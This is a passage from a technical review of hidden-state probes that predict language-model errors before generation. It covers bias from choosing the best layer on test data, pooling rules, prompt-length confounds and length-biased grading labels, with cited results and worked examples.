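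Choosing the best layer also inflates results when there is a real signal, and the inflation is then harder to notice. Mishra and colleagues reported a small lead over entropy, 0.033, using the best of 28 layers. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers, choosing the best of 28 equally good layers could by itself produce a lead of about that size. Aiersilan chose the best layer on test sets of about 80 items, so the exact peaks in that study are uncertain.

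### Choosing the layer inside the training data

The remedy is to choose the layer using data that are not used to compute the final score. With thousands of examples, one split into training, validation and test sets is enough, as in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. With a few hundred, a single test set is too small to be reliable, and nested cross-validation makes better use of the data.

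1. Divide the questions into, say, five outer folds, and keep all versions of a question in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside as the test fold.
3. Divide the other four into inner folds. For every layer, train a probe on all but one inner fold, score it on the remaining one, and repeat until each inner fold has had its turn.
4. Choose the layer with the best average inner score. Choose the pooling rule and the penalty on large weights in the same way.
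5. Train a new probe at that layer on all four folds, and score it once on the test fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each outer fold as the test fold, and average the five scores.

Any rescaling or dimension reduction must also be fitted only on the training part of each split. With 32 layers and three inner folds, the procedure requires training 480 probes to choose the layers and five more for the final scores, which takes little compute if the probes are linear.

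The chosen layer can differ between outer folds, so the final score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any single layer. To get a probe to deploy, an operator runs the inner selection once more on all the data. If the states contain no signal, the expected nested score is 0.5 no matter how many layers the search covers.

### The same bias in brain recordings

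A study from another field measured what happens when researchers change only the selection rule. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, examined neural networks that other groups had trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, along with one of their own. They trained a logistic regression at several internal stages of each network. Then they compared the stage with the best test score to the stage that a separate validation set would have chosen:

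selection penalty = best test score of any stage − test score of the validation-chosen stage

They computed this for 36 combinations of network and benchmark, half of which used untrained copies of the networks. The average penalty was 0.034 and the largest was 0.191, measured in AUROC or accuracy depending on the benchmark.

In nine of the 36 cases, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the network's output when Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on the test data, but fell more than 0.01 below the output when they chose it on validation data. On a test for Alzheimer's disease, one network's intermediate stage led the output by 0.006 when they chose it on the test data and trailed by 0.139 when they chose it on validation data.

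The penalty can't be negative, because no stage can beat the best one on the test set. It also includes cases where the validation set picked a poor stage, which is likely when the validation and test recordings come from only a few people (the Alzheimer's test set had four). The average of 0.034 is therefore an upper estimate of the inflation caused by chance alone. But it fairly measures what someone using the probe would lose, since they would have no test labels to choose a stage with.

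Eleven intermediate peaks remained under the stricter rule. The largest, a lead of 0.202 in the researchers' own network, also appeared in the untrained copy, so it came from the network's design rather than its training. Comparing against an untrained copy would be useful for language models too.

In one comparison on language models, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a fixed middle layer instead of searching for the best one. The middle layer scored 0.941, compared with 0.918 for the last layer. Middle layers therefore outperform the last layer on supplied answers, though by less than the best layer on the test data would suggest.

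### A rule that needs no labels

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the layer without error labels. Their rule uses the intrinsic dimension of the states, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two.

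To estimate it, they find the two nearest neighbors of each state and divide the distance to the second by the distance to the first. In a space of intrinsic dimension d, the ratio follows a simple law:

P(ratio > x) = x^(−d)

The median ratio is 1.41 if the dimension d is 2 and 1.07 if d is 10, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

The intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and often peaks again, at a higher value, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the return of surface details needed to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension), selects the layer at the first peak. It skips a peak if the dimension afterwards climbs without interruption to a higher value at the end of a look-ahead window (seven layers for most models).

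They claim that FEPoID consistently finds optimal or near-optimal layers and outperforms the alternatives. The most important alternative is the usual method, which is to train a probe at every layer and choose the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets or two summarization datasets. All states come from the last generated token, after the answer.

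| Model and task | Lowest validation loss | FEPoID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 0.7250 | 0.7253 | +0.0003 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 0.8457 | 0.8531 | +0.0074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, questions | 0.7853 | 0.7895 | +0.0042 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, questions | 0.7536 | 0.7542 | +0.0006 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 0.7105 | 0.7061 | −0.0044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries | 0.5910 | 0.6080 | +0.0170 |
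| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summaries | 0.7116 | 0.7711 | +0.0595 |

On questions, the two methods are practically tied, and the ordinary method does better on the smallest model. FEPoID clearly leads only on summaries. Even there, the comparison is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues chose layers by validation loss but scored them by AUROC. A probe can rank answers well and still have a high loss if its predicted risks are too extreme. They did not test choosing the layer by validation AUROC, which would have been the natural comparison.

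FEPoID took about 10 seconds to compare all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the validation method took about 30, but the time saved is not a decisive reason to choose FEPoID. FEPoID also selects a layer without error labels, but this saves little work because training a probe requires those labels anyway.

The rule reliably finds a good layer, which some others did not. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension gave an average of 0.684 on questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a rule based on the consistency of training gradients gave 0.603. Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes at the chosen layer and its neighbors. The chosen layer was at or near the best for predicting correct answers and for sorting texts by topic. This fits their explanation of the first peak but doesn't explain the second.

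The choice of token mattered more than the choice between the two selection methods. When Wang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last generated token, the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions rose from 0.725 to 0.875. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the extra text made the final state less useful. Nobody has shown that FEPoID works at the last prompt token, where every state comes from the same position in the template.

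### One layer, a validated layer or an average

Lee and colleagues also combined layers. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation within the training data, trains a separate probe on each of the best five, and averages the predicted risks. The five are usually neighbors, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen. The table gives averages over three models and three datasets, all with supplied answers.

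| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer on the test data | 0.952 |
| Average over five validated layers | 0.954 |

The five-layer average slightly beats the best single layer, even though selecting that layer on the test data gave it an unfair advantage. Averaging helps because it cancels part of each probe's own noise. Averaging all layers works less well because the weaker ones lower the score. The choice between three, five and seven layers hardly matters, since their scores differ by at most 0.002.

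A stricter nested test found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010, which Lee and colleagues call negligible. This bias is small relative to 0.954, but not relative to the 0.013 gap between their method and the fixed middle layer. The main comparison also doesn't include a single layer chosen by validation, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing a good layer from the benefit of averaging.

Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model (about layer 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset. A fixed layer is therefore a sensible choice when labels are scarce, provided it was chosen using other data on the same model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also avoid a search, by joining the states from four fixed depths between 60% and 85% of the way through the model.

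Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the most relevant test of a fixed layer for early warning. They used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B throughout, trained on the question tokens of one dataset and tested on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88, so a layer that was not tuned to the target questions still gave useful predictions. They did not run the same test with a layer chosen by validation or an average over layers, so it is unknown how much either would improve predictions made before the answer.

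## How to combine the prompt's tokens into one vector

A prompt that contains a passage and a question can have hundreds of tokens, each with its own hidden state at the chosen layer. A probe on the last prompt token uses only that token's state, so it relies on the model having moved the useful information there. Pooling over the whole prompt doesn't require the information to be in one position, but it mixes the useful states with many irrelevant ones.

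### What each rule keeps and loses

The last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, but its hidden state also reflects the template marker and the first word of the upcoming answer. Information the model doesn't use at that position may remain at earlier tokens. Gottesman and Geva, for example, used the hidden state at the end of the subject's name.

The mean gives every token equal weight, which helps when the signal is spread across the prompt and hurts when it is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose a probe measures one quantity at each of 25 tokens, with independent Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUROC when an upcoming error raises that quantity by 2 standard deviations at a single token (first row) or by 0.4 standard deviations at every token (second row).

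| Effect of an upcoming error | One token that has the signal | Mean of 25 | Maximum of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations at one token | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 standard deviations at every token | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

In the first row, averaging divides the signal by 25 but the noise only by 5. The noise at the other 24 tokens causes the loss, because if those tokens were always zero on this quantity, a probe could undo the division with a larger weight. In the second row, averaging leaves the signal at 0.4 and cuts the noise to a fifth. Real tokens share much of their variation, so averaging usually removes less noise than this.

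Assuming normally distributed noise makes the maximum over tokens look more effective than it is. Even without an error, the largest of 25 such noise values averages about 2 standard deviations above the mean, and real hidden states contain far larger outliers, especially at the first token. The maximum also misses most signals that lower a value instead of raising it.

### Attention pooling

Attention pooling sets its weights with one trained vector q, the query, which has as many entries as a hidden state and is separate from the model's own attention. Token j gets the weight

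αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ))

and the probe computes its risk from the weighted average:

risk = sigmoid(w · (α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ) + b)

The table applies this to the three-token prompt from the first section, with q = (1, 0) and the same linear probe as before, w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2.

| Token | State | q · h | Weight | w · h + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | 1 | 0.09 | −4.3 |
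| 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 3 | (2, −2) | 2 | 0.24 | 3.2 |

The pooled vector is (2.58, −0.04), and the risk is 0.82, up from 0.55 when the same probe used the mean. The last column shows why. Because the probe is linear, its total for the prompt is the weighted average of its totals for the tokens. Attention pooling gives the first token's −4.3 only 9% of the weight, compared with a third under the mean.

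If the query vector q in attention pooling is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the result is the mean. A q with a large norm puts nearly all the weight on one token, so attention pooling can also approximate the last-token rule if the last token's state is distinctive. However, the weights depend on q · h, where h is a token's hidden state, so a token with an extremely large state can get almost all the weight whether or not it is informative.

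### Attention pooling and soft labels on five models

Miftakhova and Zaytsev ran the main test of attention pooling before generation, using instruction-tuned versions of five models and three datasets (SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA). Each prompt contained a passage and a question and asked for a short answer. They trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, then tested it on 1,057 questions from SQuAD or 1,500 from Natural Questions or HotpotQA.

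The table gives AUROCs for three probes and a baseline that only counts the words in the passage and question. The linear probe uses the mean of the prompt's hidden states. This probe and the first attention probe learn from right-or-wrong labels for one greedy answer. The second attention probe learns from soft labels based on ten sampled answers.

| Dataset | Model | Length | Mean, linear probe | Attention | Attention, soft labels |
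|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.529 | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.692 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.568 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.520 | 0.703 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | 0.518 | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.531 | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.522 | 0.639 | 0.790 | 0.815 |
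| | Llama-2-7B | 0.512 | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.741 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | 0.535 | 0.594 | 0.702 | 0.716 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.509 | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.625 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.588 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.503 | 0.588 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.655 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Attention pooling helps most on SQuAD with Qwen2.5-7B, where it raises the score from 0.586 to 0.770. Soft labels raise it further, to 0.802. The mean-pooled probe was barely better than counting words in this setting, so the prompt's hidden states held a lot of information that it missed.

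On HotpotQA, the benefit of attention pooling varies by model. With ordinary labels, attention pooling does worse than the mean for Qwen2.5-3B, adds less than 0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, and adds 0.16 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Qwen2.5-7B, no pre-generation probe beats word count, which scores 0.007 higher than the best probe. That difference is too small to matter with 1,500 questions.

For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B on HotpotQA, the published scores with and without soft labels match to all four digits. Two probes trained on different labels would rarely agree that closely, so the results table may repeat one score by mistake.

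Miftakhova and Zaytsev also increased the number of sampled answers on HotpotQA from three to ten, which raised the score from 0.525 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.575 to 0.591 for Llama-2-7B. But in their main results, Llama-2-7B scores 0.655 with ten samples, not 0.591. Unless the two experiments used different settings, scores can vary between runs by more than the gain from extra samples.

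In their probes before generation, attention pooling beat the mean on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 0.02 to 0.22 for all four models they tested. These results don't support their claim that the advantage of attention pooling disappears when the answer is a single token. It disappears only in their probes on the answer, where the scores differ by at most 0.01. This is expected, because a one-token answer leaves almost nothing to pool.

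Results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options, were mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, attention pooling scored higher than the mean (0.744 versus 0.692). For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean scored 0.639 and attention pooling scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that training failed and the probe gave every prompt the same risk. Soft labels lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.570, below the 0.602 scored by question length.

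A more serious problem with the comparison between attention pooling and the mean is that the two probes may have used different layers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev put the linear probe at the last layer, but they don't state which layer the attention probe used in the main results. In a separate comparison of five depths, they found that intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative. If the attention probe used one of those, its lead reflects the choice of layer as well as the pooling.

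The study also had no probe on the last prompt token, the position most other studies use. Attention pooling beat a mean-pooled probe at the last layer in 14 of 15 cases, but the study doesn't show whether it would also beat a last-token probe.

### The same two rules at every depth

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the layer can change a comparison between pooling rules. AI agents that work through long tasks accumulate a history of searches and tool outputs, which they sometimes need to compress or consult again. The paper tests whether a model's hidden states predict these needs before the agent's next action.

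They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs. A language model labeled the points where the agent needed to compress its history or recall earlier evidence, so the labels describe memory needs, not errors. They trained two linear probes at each of several depths of Qwen3.5-9B, one on the last input token and one on the mean of all input tokens. All decision points from the same question stayed in the same split. The table gives average AUROCs over five splits.

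| Depth | Compress, last token | Compress, mean | Recall, last token | Recall, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.757 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.632 |
| Layer 8 | 0.799 | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Layer 16 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.741 |
| Layer 24 | 0.814 | 0.756 | 0.765 | 0.726 |
| Layer 32 | 0.824 | 0.708 | 0.743 | 0.692 |
| After final normalization | 0.831 | 0.712 | 0.765 | 0.696 |

A probe on the last token scores higher than a mean-pooled probe at every depth. Scores vary between splits, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.09, so the consistent direction of the gap is better evidence than its exact size. For compression, the gap grows from 0.048 at layer 16 to 0.116 at layer 32, mainly because the mean-pooled probe gets worse in the later layers. After the final normalization, the mean-pooled probe scores below a baseline that uses only input length and number of turns (0.751).

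*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) found even larger declines with states read after an answer. The AUROC of the mean-pooled probe fell from 0.862 at its best layer to 0.744 at the last layer for LLaMA 3-8B, and from 0.640 to 0.448 for Phi-3-mini. A mean-pooled probe at the last layer may therefore be a weak baseline, and a drop of this size could account for much of attention pooling's lead in the soft-target study.

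The agent task may also favor the last token more than error prediction does. The labels concern what the agent should do next, and the model prepares its next action at that token. The histories are long, so the mean includes many irrelevant tokens.

### Different tasks, different rules

Pooling affects how strongly the pooled vector can respond to changes in the input. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derived upper limits on this response for a simplified one-layer transformer. For n tokens with d-dimensional states, the limits relative to the last-token rule are:

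- 1/√n for the mean
- √n for the sum
- √min(n, d) for the maximum

For 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, these upper limits are 0.1, 10 and 10. This is why the mean is more stable, but we can't tell from upper limits whether it removes noise or useful signal in a particular case.

Ennadir and colleagues then trained small output heads on the pooled states that pretrained models computed for the input text. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B. "Learned positions" is a weighted average with one trained weight for each position in the text.

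| Task | Last token | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Learned positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying banking queries (accuracy) | 45.1% | 87.6% | 83.0% | 75.3% | 88.9% |
| Rating sentence similarity (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Predicting the next token (top-10 accuracy) | 90.6% | 56.0% | 42.7% | 32.2% | 87.4% |

Of the fixed rules, using only the last token's state is by far the best for predicting the next token and by far the worst for the other two tasks. These states come from the end of the model, where the last token's state is probably specialized for predicting the next word. This specialization may be less of a problem for a probe at a middle layer.

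The flexibility of learned weights is useful only if training succeeds. The score of exactly 0.500 on MMLU-Pro is one example of failure. Another is a more complex form of attention pooling, which averaged 51% on the banking queries with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between runs.

The differences between pooling rules can be much smaller on longer texts. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on 17 properties of a text, such as academic tone or toxicity, using passages mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. Mean pooling had an average AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. The last token beat the mean on Llama-3.1-8B (0.777 against 0.767) but not on Mistral-7B (0.751 against 0.768).

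The best pooling rule overall, a hierarchical one based on windows of tokens, scored 0.780. Its lead over using only the last token was larger on properties of intermediate difficulty, at 0.04 to 0.11. But the method for computing the probe's direction mattered more than most pooling choices. The best and worst of these methods differed by 0.15, averaged over all 19 pooling rules.

The last token does better than the mean when the task is to judge whether an answer is true. Yocam and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the state at the final answer token. With each method at its best layer, the last token beat the mean by 0.13 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Phi-3-mini and 0.04 for LLaMA 3-8B. The LLaMA gap could be noise, since there were only about 150 test items.

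Part of the gap may come from the question's own tokens, whose states are the same whether the answer that follows is true or false. Including them in the mean makes it vary between questions in ways that don't help the probe judge the answer. This problem doesn't arise before generation, when the probe has to predict errors from the question itself.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with the maximum over all tokens on TruthfulQA questions with true or false answers and Yelp reviews with positive or negative sentiment. The last token separated the classes better for both tasks in all three models. They also trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict, before any answer, whether a model would get a PopQA question right in at least one of six attempts, but they did not compare pooling rules for this probe.

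| Study | Tokens pooled | What the probe or head predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | passage and question, before the answer | the model's own errors | attention usually beats the mean, possibly at different layers |
| Wang and colleagues | all input before the agent's next action | memory needs | last token beats the mean |
| Yocam and colleagues | text that ends with an answer | whether the answer is true | last token beats the mean |
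| Sadeghi and Becker | question with an answer, or a review | truth or sentiment | last token beats the maximum |
| Agarwal | passages, mostly 300–500 tokens | properties of the text | mean and last token are close |
| Ennadir and colleagues | input text | topic, similarity or next token | mean for the first two, last token for the third |

Only the first row concerns predicting a model's own errors before it answers. The other rows can help in choosing which rules to try, but they don't show which rule works best for an early warning. Neither do results from averaging over the generated tokens, as Wang did for financial questions. Someone building a pre-generation probe should compare the last prompt token, the mean and attention pooling at every candidate layer, and choose the combination using only the training data.

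### Changing the input instead of the pooling rule

A probe can also read the hidden state at a single token position and change what the model computes there. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few trainable vectors among the input token embeddings. It trains them together with a linear probe, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the state at the chosen position becomes more useful for predicting errors.

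The method trains M inserted vectors of d entries each and a linear probe, for a total of M · d + d + 1 parameters. With five vectors of 4,096 entries, the total is 24,577, compared with 4,097 for the probe alone. Inserting the vectors only at the beginning worked best in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, which makes sense because every later token can then attend to them.

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When states were read after the answer, AUROC was 0.03 to 0.11 higher with the trained vectors than with an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The ninth, the smallest model on MedQA, showed no reliable gain.

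Mrykhin and Malykh then applied the method before the answer, keeping the settings they had chosen for use after it. In eight of nine combinations, it outperformed even the linear probe on states from after the answer. An ordinary probe on one prompt token can therefore miss information that the model could make available at that point.

The size of the gain is less certain. The baseline linear probe's layer was tuned, but its penalty on large weights was kept at a single value, so tuning the penalty too might have narrowed the gap.

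The trained vectors also helped little with transfer to new kinds of questions. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, apparently with states from after the answer. The method scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on MedQA and 0.516 on GSM8K. The linear probe did better on GSM8K, at 0.568.

Training takes a lot of compute because every update runs the whole model. It took about 85 GPU minutes for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on GSM8K. If the vectors come at the beginning, a deployed system would also need to process the prompt twice, once with them for the warning and once without them for the answer.

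## Prompt length as a false signal

A probe can score well by measuring length. This can happen even when the error labels are correct, if longer prompts are harder and the hidden state encodes prompt length.

Labels can also be wrong in a way that depends on the length of the answer. For instance, if any response that contains the reference answer counts as correct, a long response has more chances to pass than a short one. A pre-generation probe can pick up this bias too, if the prompt's hidden state predicts how long the answer will be.

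### How pooling lets length in

Suppose a prompt has T tokens, each with a hidden state of 4,096 entries, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. These states contain no information about the question, but under most pooling rules the pooled vector still reveals T.

| Tokens (T) | Norm of last token | Norm of sum | Norm of mean | Expected maximum in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
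| 20 | 64 | 286 | 14.3 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 64 | 453 | 9.1 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 64 | 905 | 4.5 | 2.75 |

Random vectors partly cancel when we add them, so the norm of the sum grows as √T rather than T. The mean is the sum divided by T, so its norm shrinks as 1/√T. The maximum rises because more draws give more chances of a large value.

A linear probe can't use all of these differences, because it computes a weighted sum of the entries, not their norm. The sum and the mean of these random states point in random directions, so the probe's output is zero on average at every length. But every entry of the maximum tends to rise with prompt length, so averaging the 4,096 entries of the max vector would rank a 21-token prompt above a 20-token prompt in about 97% of pairs.

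Real token states also share a common component, which makes length readable from their sum too. If we add the same vector μ to each of T token states, the shared part of the sum is T · μ, so it grows in proportion to length. Suppose μ has a norm of 16, a quarter of the norm of each token's random part. At 20 tokens, the shared part of the sum has a norm of 320 and the random part has a norm of 286. At 200 tokens, the norms are 3,200 and 905. A linear probe that points along μ therefore measures length almost directly.

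When the hidden states are averaged, their shared part stays at 16 regardless of prompt length, so it gives a linear probe no length signal, although a nonlinear classifier can still use the norm. A very large first-token state is an exception, because its contribution to the mean shrinks in inverse proportion to prompt length. Reading only the last prompt token avoids these pooling effects, but its state can still reflect length because the model encodes token positions.

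### Prompt length and code correctness

The most thorough test of prompt length at the last prompt token is Di Cicco's pre-generation study of 444 coding tasks from all three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench.

He saved the states of layers 29 to 36 and chose the layer by nested cross-validation over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 splits, but the eight layers scored within 0.005 of one another in cross-validation. He saved no states from earlier layers, one of which may work better.

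| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, raw | 0.881 |
| Hidden state, after residualization | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

Residualization removes the part of the hidden state that prompt length predicts. Di Cicco applied it as follows.

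1. Take the training prompts of one split. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, fit a straight line that predicts the value xⱼ from the number of prompt tokens T: predicted xⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ · T.
2. Subtract the prediction from each training state: residual xⱼ = xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ · T).
3. Subtract it from the test states too, using the same aⱼ and bⱼ.
4. Train and score the probe on the residuals, with the same rescaling, dimension reduction and penalty as before.
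5. Repeat all of this for every split.

After step 2, no dimension correlates linearly with length in the training data, but curved effects remain. For example, a dimension that equaled the square of the prompt's length before step 2 would still depend on length afterward.

| Length (hundreds of tokens) | Value | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.67 | −0.67 |
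| 3 | 9 | 8.67 | +0.33 |

The residual from a linear fit on prompt length T still separates medium prompts from short and long ones, and a linear probe can use that separation if medium prompts have a different error rate. Changes in spread also remain, such as the shrinking norm of mean-pooled hidden states as prompts get longer, because the fit captures only how the average value changes with length. Adding terms such as log T and T² would remove more of the nonlinear dependence on length.

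However, any nonlinear effect of length that remained after residualization can't explain Di Cicco's result. The three nonlinear models could have fit any curved relation between length and failure, but none scored above 0.657. Even if residualization had removed nothing, length alone would fall far short of 0.842.

The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 is harder to interpret because it doesn't measure how much the probe relied on length. Under the rule we used earlier, independent signals add up in z², where z is the point on a bell curve that corresponds to the AUROC, so removing a length signal worth 0.657 from a total of 0.881 leaves 0.866. We would expect this loss of 0.015 even from a probe that measured only difficulty, if difficulty rose with length. The remaining loss of 0.024 may be noise.

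Other features of the question could still explain the probe's predictions after length is ruled out. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with predictions based on the benchmark's own difficulty levels or the words of the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested word frequencies on LiveCodeBench, and for one model these predicted success slightly better than the probe did.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may also have made his labels depend on answer length, and correcting for prompt length would not remove this effect. Of the 266 tasks that failed at first, the model solved only 20 in up to four further attempts, even though it received the error output each time. The model may have been unable to solve the others, or their programs may not have fit within the limit. He doesn't report how many attempts reached it.

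### When answer length biases the label

Answer length can mislead a pre-generation probe only if the prompt's hidden state predicts that length, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that it does. The paper trained linear probes at the last prompt position to predict how many tokens the model would write. On natural-language datasets, their error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error of always guessing the median length. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the average error was 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for guessing the median. In one setting, prompt length and word frequencies alone gave about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess, so part of this signal is available from the prompt's text.

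Whether long answers gain or lose depends on the grading rule. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference. Precision is the matching share of the answer's words, recall is the matching share of the reference's words, and the usual score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the passing score is 0.3. "The capital is Paris" passes with a score of 0.40, but "It is the city of Paris" scores 0.29 and fails.

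*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this rule distorts the evaluation of error detectors. Its detectors use finished answers, so its results are evidence about answer length, not prompt length. The paper scored six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, once against ROUGE-L labels and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently failed under ROUGE-L, whether or not they were correct.

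The biggest changes were for Mistral on NQ-Open. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own answer, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread, fell from 0.873 to 0.669. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its apparent success may have come from length.

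The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, calculated by dividing the change by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. For Llama, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed.

People also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination flags, compared with 74% of the judge's. (The paper's own figures contradict the parts of its text that credit ROUGE-L with high precision.) The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers.

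In another experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers once raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and repeating them four times raised it to 0.964. The repetitions added no new claims, so the higher score can't reflect better detection of false claims.

Better labels weaken the link between answer length and errors but don't remove it. Wrong answers still tended to be longer when the judge labeling them didn't penalize length. With the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.77 and 0.73.

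### Why biased labels do more harm than noisy ones

Labeling mistakes can make a detector look less skilled than it is or make it appear to have skill it lacks. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that which of these happens depends on whether the mistakes are related to the detector's score.

If they are unrelated, the measured AUROC moves toward 0.5. Let α be the share of answers labeled wrong that are actually right, and β the share labeled right that are actually wrong. Then:

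measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Every detector's AUROC moves closer to 0.5 by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same apart from sampling noise.

Now suppose the grading rule's mistakes depend on length. In a set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, half of each group is long, so length does not predict correctness. The rule wrongly fails 40 of the 50 long right answers.

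| | Labeled wrong | Labeled right |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 90 | 10 |
| Short | 50 | 50 |

A useless detector that measures only length now scores 0.74 instead of 0.50. A perfect detector's score falls from 1.00 to 0.86, even though it classifies every answer correctly.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven grading rules on four models and four datasets. Detectors that only counted tokens or characters were competitive when the grading rule compared words or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. How well their probes appeared to work also depended strongly on the grading rule. Those probes read the final answer token, so this evidence also comes from after the answer. Language-model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best with four annotators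 who each graded the same 450 answers.

They also tested a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall. Extra words don't lower its score, but a model can pass by listing several answers, one of which is correct. A rule that marks any response containing the reference answer as correct has the same weakness. Long answers therefore tend to score lower under F1 and higher under recall, so a probe that predicts answer length could appear to predict errors under both rules, with opposite signs. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used such a containment rule, but their prompts asked for short answers, which limits the problem.

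### Errors that come with length

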